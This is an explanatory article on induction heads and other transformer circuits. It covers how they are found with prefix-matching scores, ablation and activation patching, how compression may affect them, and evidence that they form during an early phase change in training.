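# Induction heads and other simple transformer circuits: how they form, what they compute and whether they survive compression

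## Attention heads, circuits and the ways to test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's weights and internal activity produce its outputs. Researchers look for circuits, which are small groups of parts that together carry out one recognizable computation. The best-studied case in language models is the induction head, a part that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability that the model will predict the word that came after it.

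To make a trained model cheaper to run, developers often compress it before deploying it. An explanation of the original model is then useful only if the circuit it describes still exists in the compressed model, which the usual quality scores don't measure.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the loss

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary, often around 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which contains a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

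Each layer of the model contains several attention heads and an MLP. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) is a feed-forward block that processes each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream and leave what was already there in place. If $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ the summed output of the heads in layer $k$ and $m_k$ the output of the MLP in that layer, the stream after $L$ layers is

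$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, Anthropic, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. A head in a late layer can use what a head in an early layer wrote, even with many layers in between.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The next-token loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, is the exponential of that average.

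### Where a head attends and what it writes

Even mid-sized models have a large number of heads: Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 in each of its 32 layers. In the notation of Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, a single head computes

$$\text{head}(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x\,W_{QK}\,x^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right) x\,W_{OV}$$

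Here each row of $x$ holds the residual stream at one token position. The head's internal width, $d_h$, is often 64 or 128. The mask $M$ rules out attention to later positions. The product $x W_{QK} x^T$ gives a score for every pair of positions, and the softmax turns the scores for each position into weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern.

$W_{QK}$, called the QK circuit, combines the head's query and key weights and determines where the head attends. $W_{OV}$, the OV circuit, combines the value and output weights and determines what the head writes once it attends. Researchers can study the two separately. Elhage and colleagues propose running the model once to record all attention patterns, then again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalization, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so ordinary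 matrix algebra is enough to analyze them.

The OV circuit has no access to the word from which the head attends, and this can cause errors. In a one-layer model, a head may learn to attend from "in" back to "keep" and make "mind" more likely, which helps predict "keep ... in mind". If the same head also helps predict "keep ... at bay", it must make "bay" more likely whenever it attends to "keep", so it also raises the probability of "keep ... in bay". Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently in their one-layer models.

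Multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry, or about 2.5 billion cells for 50,000 tokens. Each cell shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers an output token's logit. In a head that copies, the diagonal cells, which show each token's effect on its own logit, are mostly positive.

### Why an attention pattern is not enough

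Attention patterns are easy to plot, but they show only where a head attends, not how it changes the prediction. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, head 7 of layer 10 attends from "and" back to "love" in the prompt "All's fair in love and". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that earlier parts of the model already favor "love" as the next word, and that this head lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Someone who saw only the plot could mistake this for copying "love" into the prediction. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head's OV circuit lowers most.

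Strong attention can also have little effect. Many heads attend to a default position, such as the first token, when they find no match, and they move almost nothing from it.

### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

A circuit in the general sense is larger than the QK or OV circuit of one head. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines it as a subgraph of the model's computation that contributes to a particular behavior. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and its edges are the flows of information between them. A search for a circuit usually begins with a screening of all the heads that takes little compute.

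To screen for induction heads, Crosbie and Shutova draw 50 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common 4% of the vocabulary, and repeat the sequence four times. For each head, they average the attention from each token to the tokens that directly followed its earlier occurrences. The head's prefix-matching score is the mean over five such sequences. An ideal induction head would score 1. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and a few scored as high as 0.98.

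In ordinary prose, a head may attend to a word simply because that word tends to come next in English. Random sequences remove this possibility. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applied the same procedure to SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text, and found a similar distribution of high-scoring heads for text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture of the two.

The prefix-matching score measures only the QK side of a head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also require copying, meaning that the head's output must raise the logit of the attended token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) measures this with a separate copying score, based on whether the eigenvalues of the OV table are positive. Crosbie and Shutova leave copying out and acknowledge that their score is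 a proxy. This is somewhat risky, because Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores. A high prefix-matching score therefore makes a head a candidate, but showing how it affects the output requires other tests.

### Measuring a component's effect on the answer

Most of these tests need a single number for the model's behavior, usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the right answer to the prompt "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", so the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". A negative value means the model ranks the wrong name higher. A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference.

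In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favour the logit difference over other metrics, mainly because effects on logits add up, unlike effects on probabilities. Adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its initial probability. But they warn that an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the logit of a confident wrong answer more than that of the right one. The logit difference then improves even though the right answer's logit has not risen, so the two logits are worth checking individually.

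Direct logit attribution measures how much each component directly contributes to the logit difference. The final residual stream vector is the sum of the components' outputs, so the experimenter can multiply each output by the unembedding matrix separately, treating the final normalization as a fixed rescaling. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a name that has occurred twice contributes +1 in favor of "Mary", whatever the other components do. The method misses indirect effects, so a head that only changes where a later head attends may have a measured contribution near zero even though the behavior depends on it.

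### Ablation and patching

In an ablation, the experimenter removes a component's output and observes what the model loses. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of reference texts, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Ablation experiments also need controls. When Crosbie and Shutova ablated the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, they also ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, to distinguish the loss of a specific function from general damage.

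Ablation can make a component look less important than it is. Some models contain backup heads, which contribute little in a normal run but take over when another head is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup restores about 70% of the lost contribution. Some compensation also happens without backup heads. The suppressing head in GPT-2 small lowers the scores of words that other heads have promoted, so ablating those other heads leaves it nothing to suppress, which offsets part of the loss. In one test on the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair to this head and a similar one.

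Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of interpretability techniques for non-experts, gives an example with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter stores the activations. In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Whatever the prompts have in common stays constant, so the choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda note that using "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source would instead locate where the model represents the language of the prompt.

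The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a clean run into a corrupted one shows whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying from a corrupted run into a clean one shows whether it is necessary. If component C needs input from both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the behavior, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two inputs, restoring either one restores the behavior, and corrupting only one leaves it intact. *PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere, which would be wrong when C needs both inputs and only one has been restored.

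An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Path patching changes only the connection between two chosen components, while the rest of the model receives the original signal. Unlike ordinary patching, it can distinguish a head that affects the output only through a second head from one that affects the output directly and whose signal the second head amplifies. Testing every connection by hand is slow, and Barez and colleagues describe two automated versions. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backward from the output, patches each connection in turn and deletes those whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients, which is much faster but less exact.

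The connections that remain form a candidate circuit. It is necessary if ablating it degrades the behavior, and sufficient if the behavior persists when the experimenter replaces all activations outside it with those from a corrupted run. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behavior.

There is a further difficulty with evidence from one component at a time, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, set out formally. Say that patching head B changes the logit difference by 0.5. Would it still do so if an upstream head A had changed as well? Reduce the outputs of the two heads to single numbers $a$ and $b$, let $a_0$ be the normal value of $a$, and assume that B responds to A according to $b = ma + c$. Patching A lets B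 recompute, so the model stays on that line. Patching B leaves $a$ at $a_0$. The expression

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero in both situations, and no amount of single patching can reveal whether the mechanism contains such a term. A general formula of third degree in $a$ and $b$ has ten coefficients, of which single patches can constrain only seven combinations. The undetectable share is 30% for two heads and rises to 71.4% for five.

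Changing both heads together shows whether the effect of one depends on the other, which single patches can miss. Kadu and colleagues did this for one connection in the circuit behind the IOI task in GPT-2 small. In the median run, the effect of the later head changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so single patches gave a usable answer, at least for this connection. Kadu and colleagues regard the result as exploratory because the comparison with control heads remained unresolved.

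### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from information in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses. One is few-shot task accuracy. The prompt contains several solved examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the experimenter counts how often the model solves a new one. Crosbie and Shutova use the term in this sense. The other is the fall in loss along a text, where later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context. Olsson and colleagues take the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative score means more in-context learning.

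The loss-based score and few-shot accuracy can differ considerably. After early training, Olsson and colleagues found roughly the same loss-based score for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicts better throughout, but gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, well before the 50th. Nobody would expect the two models to perform equally well on few-shot translation. A fall in loss is therefore weak evidence about few-shot accuracy until someone has measured both.

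### Distillation, pruning and quantization

Distillation trains a smaller student model to match the outputs of a larger teacher. The student typically learns from the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which contain more information than the correct token alone. The basic training objective includes no term for the teacher's heads or circuits.

Pruning deletes weights, neurons, heads or layers from a trained model, usually those that rank lowest on some measure of importance. Developers often train the pruned model a little further to recover lost performance.

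Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits. It keeps every component but makes the numbers less precise. Four-bit quantization, for example, maps each weight to one of only 16 values.

A model compressed by any of these procedures may keep nearly the same average scores as the original and still compute its answers differently. Barez and colleagues point out that results on a finite test set do not guarantee that a particular mechanism produced them. Crosbie and Shutova cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who removed up to 70% of the attention heads of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, with minimal decline on a range of tasks. If removing that many heads barely changes the scores, the scores are a poor guide to which heads still contribute to the answers.

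Averaging also makes damage to a small share of tokens look minor. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a test text depend on copying from earlier in the text, and compression adds 1 to the loss on each of them, which cuts the probability of the right token to about 37% of its former value. The average loss rises by 0.02, and a perplexity of 20 becomes 20.4. Few developers would reject a model over that difference, but the same damage would affect nearly every token in a task that consists of copying, such as reproducing a serial number from the prompt.

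## The induction head in a two-layer transformer

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in 2021 while studying very small transformers. Their models had no MLPs and at most two layers, typically with 12 heads of width 64 per layer. Leaving out the MLPs is a drastic simplification, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but it lets researchers analyze the models with matrix algebra alone.

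### What a single layer can do

Without any attention layer, a model predicts from the current token alone, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds rules that link an earlier source token, the current token and the token to predict. Elhage and colleagues call these rules skip-trigrams. In the skip-trigram "keep ... in mind", an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in".

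Many of these rules copy earlier tokens. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the logits of the tokens they attended to. Some of the copying is specialized. The tokenizer has a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it, as at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

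A one-layer head can only attend to earlier tokens that are plausible next words based on the training data. In the sequence A B C D A, this gives a good prediction if B often followed A in training. If A and B are the first name and surname of someone who never appeared in the training data, the head has learned nothing that favors B over C or D.

An attention head computes the key at each position from the residual stream there, which before any attention contains only the token itself and perhaps its position. The key at B can therefore encode B's identity or position, but not the fact that B came after an A. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A have no information in common at this stage, so comparing them cannot show that B is the right place to attend.

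### A lower bound for one layer

A very wide single layer might still find a way around this. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, worked out how wide it would have to be. In their version of the task, the model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of each token and output the token right after it, or a blank symbol if there is no earlier occurrence. They proved that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision can do this for sequences of length $n$ only if

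$$h \cdot m \cdot p = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits. Bob has a number between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit at that position. Alice may send Bob one message. She doesn't know which bit he wants, so the message must contain at least $k$ bits of information.

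Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second. Alice puts her bits in the second, fourth and sixth places of a sequence. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants, a zero before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. The sequence is then 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. A model that solves the induction task must respond to the final question mark with the token that followed the earlier one, which is the bit Bob wants.

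A head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. In a single layer, each position's contribution depends only on its own token, its place and the final question mark, which both players know. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits without knowing Bob's number. She sends the result, roughly $m$ numbers of $p$ bits for each head, and Bob adds his own part and computes the answer. The message has $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor, and must have at least $k$. This method fails with a second layer, because Alice's tokens would already contain information about Bob's tokens next to them.

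Sanford and colleagues let the model do anything with the attention output, so adding an MLP after the single attention layer would not help. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

The theorem doesn't exclude a one-layer solution for models of realistic width. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, dimension 768 and 16-bit numbers, the product of these three values is about 147,000. That is far more than the 2,048 tokens that Elhage and colleagues' models could read at once, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant in its bound. The evidence from training is more direct. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which two-layer models learned the task and one-layer models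 had difficulty.

### How two heads work together

A head in the second layer reads a residual stream that the first layer has already changed. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds, according to which part of the later head receives the earlier head's output:

- Q-composition: the output enters the later head's queries and changes from which tokens it attends strongly to a given position.
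- K-composition: the output enters its keys and changes which positions attract attention.
- V-composition: the output enters its values and changes what the head moves once it attends.

Two heads linked by V-composition behave like one additional head with its own attention pattern. Such pairs made little difference in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. That model's induction heads relied on K-composition. On the sequence A B ... A, the circuit works as follows.

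1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the A before it and writes "the preceding token was A" into the residual stream at B.
2. In the second layer, the induction head's key weights read this note, so the key at B now stands for A.
3. At the second A, the induction head's query encodes the current token, which is also A. Query and key match, and the head attends to B.
4. The OV circuit reads the identity of B itself from the same position and raises the logit of B.

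The algebra is short. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and assume that the previous-token head attends entirely to the position before. Ignoring the other heads, the residual stream at $j$ is then $x_j = e_j + e_{j-1} W_{OV}^{prev}$. Putting this into the induction head's score $x_i W_{QK} x_j^T$ gives four terms. The important one is

$$e_i \; W_{QK} \left(W_{OV}^{prev}\right)^{T} e_{j-1}^{T},$$

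which compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If the matrix product in the middle gives high values to identical tokens, the head will attend to whatever followed the current token earlier. The rule is the same for every A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices through which they interact and compare the size of the product with the sizes of the separate matrices. For K-composition, the measure is

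$$\frac{\left\| W_{QK}^{late} \left(W_{OV}^{early}\right)^{T} \right\|_F}{\left\| W_{QK}^{late} \right\|_F \left\| W_{OV}^{early} \right\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. From this they subtract the value they would expect for random matrices. In the diagram they first published, the only sizable composition ran from one previous-token head to the induction heads. They later found a bug in their software. The corrected diagram still has this connection, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even this tiny model is less tidy than it first appeared.

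GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream, which makes another mechanism possible. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 work by "pointer arithmetic". An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The induction head's query shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to B. This is Q-composition, and it needs no previous-token head. An attention plot would look the same for both mechanisms.

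### A worked example

Take the sequence A B C D A, with the second A as the current token. Suppose the induction head gives a score of 8 to the position whose preceding token was A, and zero to the other four. After the softmax, B receives

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 4} = \frac{2981}{2985} \approx 0.999.$$

With a matching score of only 2, the weight on B is $7.39 / 11.39$, or about 0.65.

| Position | Token | Preceding token | Attention if a match scores 8 | Attention if a match scores 2 |
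|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0.0003 | 0.088 |
| 2 | B | A | 0.999 | 0.649 |
| 3 | C | B | 0.0003 | 0.088 |
| 4 | D | C | 0.0003 | 0.088 |
| 5 | A | D | 0.0003 | 0.088 |

Suppose the OV circuit adds to each token's logit 5 times the fraction of attention that token receives. At a score of 8, B gains 4.99 and C almost nothing, which multiplies the odds of B against C by about 147. At a score of 2, B gains 3.24 and C gains 0.44, which multiplies the odds by only about 17.

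In a longer text, the matching score must be higher to keep the same share of attention on B. If the sequence has 2,048 tokens and every other position still scores zero, a matching score of 8 puts only 59% of the attention on B. Getting back to 99.9% would take a score of about 14.5.

Spreading attention more widely can also be useful. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) compares the circuit with older language models that predicted the next word by counting short word sequences. Those models smoothed their predictions by mixing the counts for long contexts with those for shorter ones and reserving some probability for continuations they had never seen. The paper proves that a two-layer induction circuit with soft attention can do something similar, because positions that match the context only partly still receive some weight. Small trained models smoothed in this way when their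 input had no special token at the start. With such a token, they behaved more like models that add a constant to every count.

### Testing for copying and matching

If this account is right, the OV circuit of an induction head should raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to, and the matrix product in the QK circuit should favor identical tokens. Each of these is a table with billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarize it by its eigenvalues. If $M$ is the OV table and $v$ a weighted combination of tokens for which $Mv = \lambda v$, attending to this combination changes the logits by $\lambda$ times the same combination. A positive $\lambda$ therefore points to a set of tokens, such as plural words, that raise one another's logits. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. The ratio

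$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

is 1 if all of them are positive. It is cheap to compute, since a head of width 64 has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues.

Positive eigenvalues show copying on average, which is weaker than copying of every token. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the ratio as strong evidence, but not as proof.

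In the two-layer model, all the induction heads scored near the maximum on both the OV and QK tests. The QK result may be circular, because the heads were selected for strong K-composition and the QK test examines the same connection. But a strong connection can have positive or negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not favor positive ones. The heads also passed a test on random tokens repeated three times.

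MLPs make this kind of weight analysis much harder, so for larger models Olsson and colleagues rely on scores from random tokens. Their prefix-matching score works like Crosbie and Shutova's, but uses 25 tokens and puts a start token in front. For the copying score, they take the head's direct effect on the logits, discard everything below the mean, and calculate what share of the remaining increase goes to the attended token. They then rescale this share to run from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, both scores agree well with the eigenvalue measures.

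Without a start token, some heads that match prefixes on real text get unusually low scores on random sequences, probably because they have no default position to attend to when nothing matches. Otherwise, random tokens are a reasonable substitute for ordinary input, at least for matching. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* also calculated the scores on prompts with solved examples and found a similar distribution across heads.

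### Longer and looser matches

In ordinary prose, a one-token match is often weak evidence of what comes next. "The" occurs many times on a page, followed by a different word nearly every time. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in a seven-billion-parameter model as it processed prose. A position that followed a two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as one that followed a single-token match, and one that followed a three-token match drew even more. The classic one-token route accounted for less than 2% of all attention. This small share doesn't show that the route is unimportant, since much of the remaining attention may go to default positions.

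A two-layer transformer can also match longer contexts. An induction head can do this by reading from one head that attends one token back and another that attends further back, which Elhage and colleagues saw in some two-layer models. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to represent induction over a context of any fixed length, whereas an earlier construction needed three.

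An induction head can also match tokens that are similar but not identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that repeats random sequences and also helps with translation. When a text gives the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier language that corresponds to the next word of the translation. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, but its copying score is 0.20. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further.

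Another head in the same model handles a small classification task. Each line of the prompt contains two words and a label, and the label depends on whether the words are, for example, a month and an animal or a color and a fruit. On a range of such problems, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines in the same category as the current line. It skips many lines that share a word with the current one but belong to a different category.

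Olsson and colleagues could not trace how these heads worked because the model was too large and contained MLPs. Four years later, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) did this for a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their tool, also called HeadVis, lets users interactively inspect attention heads across large amounts of text. It breaks each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognizable properties of the text. It also breaks down what the head writes in this way.

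In one poem, the head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line, to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" does not occur earlier, so literal induction would have no match. The largest contribution to the attention score comes from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The main feature the head reads for its output represents a line break, and the main feature it writes makes the model more likely to produce one. The head copies in the same way as a literal induction head but matches similar sounds instead of identical tokens, so in the equation above, a feature for a sound would replace the token's identity.

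This probably doesn't hold for every fuzzy head. A head that attends to a French word when the next word should be German cannot simply copy that word, which fits the translation head's low copying score. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". Literal copying was common among induction heads in early layers, and looser matching was common among those in the middle layers. Their induction score measures attention to literal matches in ordinary text, so it does not detect looser matching.

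### What a narrow test can miss

Luger and colleagues warn that a head's behavior on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that one head in the same model helps calculate the width of a line of text. On ordinary data, the head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". It attends strongly only when the year is between 1000 and 1986. The researchers found this limit only when they tried one year after another in a fixed sentence, because the attention plots and feature analysis had not revealed it.

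Another head seems to identify content that the model is about to repeat, such as the answer to a question. It was thought to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question.

Composition can make an attention plot misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written features for Zambia at the position of the "a". The later head's keys then read those features. This is K-composition again, but it can't be inferred from the two words alone. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

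A high score on repeated random tokens shows what an induction head can do, but not what it does on other inputs. More people can now check this because Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version of HeadVis with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models.

### Replacing heads with short programs

A program is easier to test than a verbal description, because it makes a definite prediction for every text. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, recorded the attention patterns of every head in four models on simple children's stories. They gave summaries of the patterns to a language model, which wrote Python functions to reproduce them from the text alone. After one round of corrections, they compared each program's attention matrix $\hat{A}$ with the real one, $A$:

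$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

A perfect match scores 1. For each head, Hayes and colleagues then chose the best program from the whole collection. The average score was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B, although their appendix gives lower averages of 61% and 67% for the first two. In 95.8% of cases for GPT-2, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. This suggests that many of the programs describe general attention patterns and contain little that is specific to the particular head.

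In the more demanding test, the models ran with programs supplying the attention patterns of some heads, while the original OV circuits still determined what those heads wrote. When a quarter of the heads were replaced in this way, starting with those that the programs fitted best, perplexity rose by as little as 16%. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of the heads had been replaced. Accuracy on question-answering tasks held up until 30–40% of the heads had been replaced.

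In TinyLlama, removing up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs, so part of this success does not depend on the programs. Hayes and colleagues infer that the heads that the programs fit best mostly attend to a default position and contribute little. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs did less damage than removing them at every level tested, so the programs do seem to preserve something those models use.

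The IoU score is a poor guide to induction heads in particular, because they too attend to the first token when they find no match. If a head does so at 90% of positions and attends to a real match at the other 10%, a program that always attends to the first token would score 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, without reproducing any induction. Testing a program for such a head would require text with many repetitions and a separate score for the positions where a match exists.

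## The abrupt appearance of induction heads in Anthropic's 2022 models

Elhage and colleagues derived the induction circuit from the weights of finished models. The following year, Olsson and colleagues, from the same group at Anthropic, studied how it forms. They found that induction heads appear during a short period early in training, and that models acquire most of their in-context learning in the same period. They proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large language models.

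"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses "in-context learning" to mean the fall in a model's loss from earlier to later tokens in a text, not few-shot accuracy. The paper describes its evidence for large models as preliminary and indirect.

### The models and the six arguments

The study covers 34 decoder-only transformers, each trained once. Twelve are small, with one to six layers. Half of these have only attention layers, and the other half also have MLPs. Six full-scale models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The rest are small models trained only on books, and models with a modified attention mechanism, along with their controls.

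For each saved snapshot of a model, Olsson and colleagues measured the loss on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. The in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th, so losses of 2.6 and 3.0 give a score of −0.4. Barez and colleagues explain that a model's general competence affects both positions, so the difference isolates the gain from additional context. A gain of 0.4 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm) means that the probability of the right token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the later position.

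Olsson and colleagues give six arguments for the hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The table shows how strong they consider the evidence from each one. "Interventional" means that they changed the model's design and observed what happened in training.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heads and ability appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
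| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Ablating the heads removes the ability | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No data |
| 4. Some induction heads do abstract tasks | None | None | Plausibility only |
| 5. The mechanism should produce the ability | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy only |

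They rate the evidence higher for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute at least some in-context learning. They call it strong and causal for small models of both kinds, and medium for large models.

### A sudden change early in training

Early in training, the 500th token is less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th. The gap then widens quickly to about 0.4 nats and stays there for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change, a short stretch of training in which a measured ability rises abruptly. They place it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1–2% of a large model's training, though their technical details give a somewhat earlier range for the small models, about 1 to 3 billion.

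The prefix-matching scores of individual heads rise in the same window. Unlike deeper models, one-layer models never form induction heads, and their in-context learning never improves much.

The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens is arbitrary, but it doesn't seem to create the effect. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops falling after about the 50th token of a text, whereas after the phase change it keeps falling well beyond that point.

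The change also appears in the ordinary training curve as a small bump where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. This is the only place where the curve is not convex. The curve averages the loss over all kinds of tokens, so a change is visible only if it affects many of them, and learning a skill such as arithmetic affects too few.

To see whether predictions change in other ways, the researchers recorded each snapshot's loss on one token from each of the 10,000 texts. They reduced these lists of losses to the two directions in which the snapshots differ most. On the resulting plot, every model with more than one layer follows a path that turns sharply during the phase change.

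The models' predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* suggest that they have learned to copy from earlier text. "The Dursleys" occurs several times, and the models become much better at predicting its last token, "leys". They become worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" on both earlier occasions. An induction head would produce both changes. A general improvement in language modeling explains them less well, though this is only one passage.

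### Reasons to doubt that the timing shows a cause

More than 75% of the final in-context learning score forms during the phase change, but Olsson and colleagues call it naive to credit induction heads with that whole share. Models might learn to combine heads in different layers during the phase change. Other mechanisms that need several heads would then form at the same time as induction heads, and some of the improvement could come from those.

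The timing is imprecise for the larger models. The small models have 200 snapshots each, but the full-scale models have only 14 or 15, at intervals that double each time. In the full-scale models with up to 16 layers, successive snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies within the reported window. Two changes more than a billion tokens apart could therefore look simultaneous.

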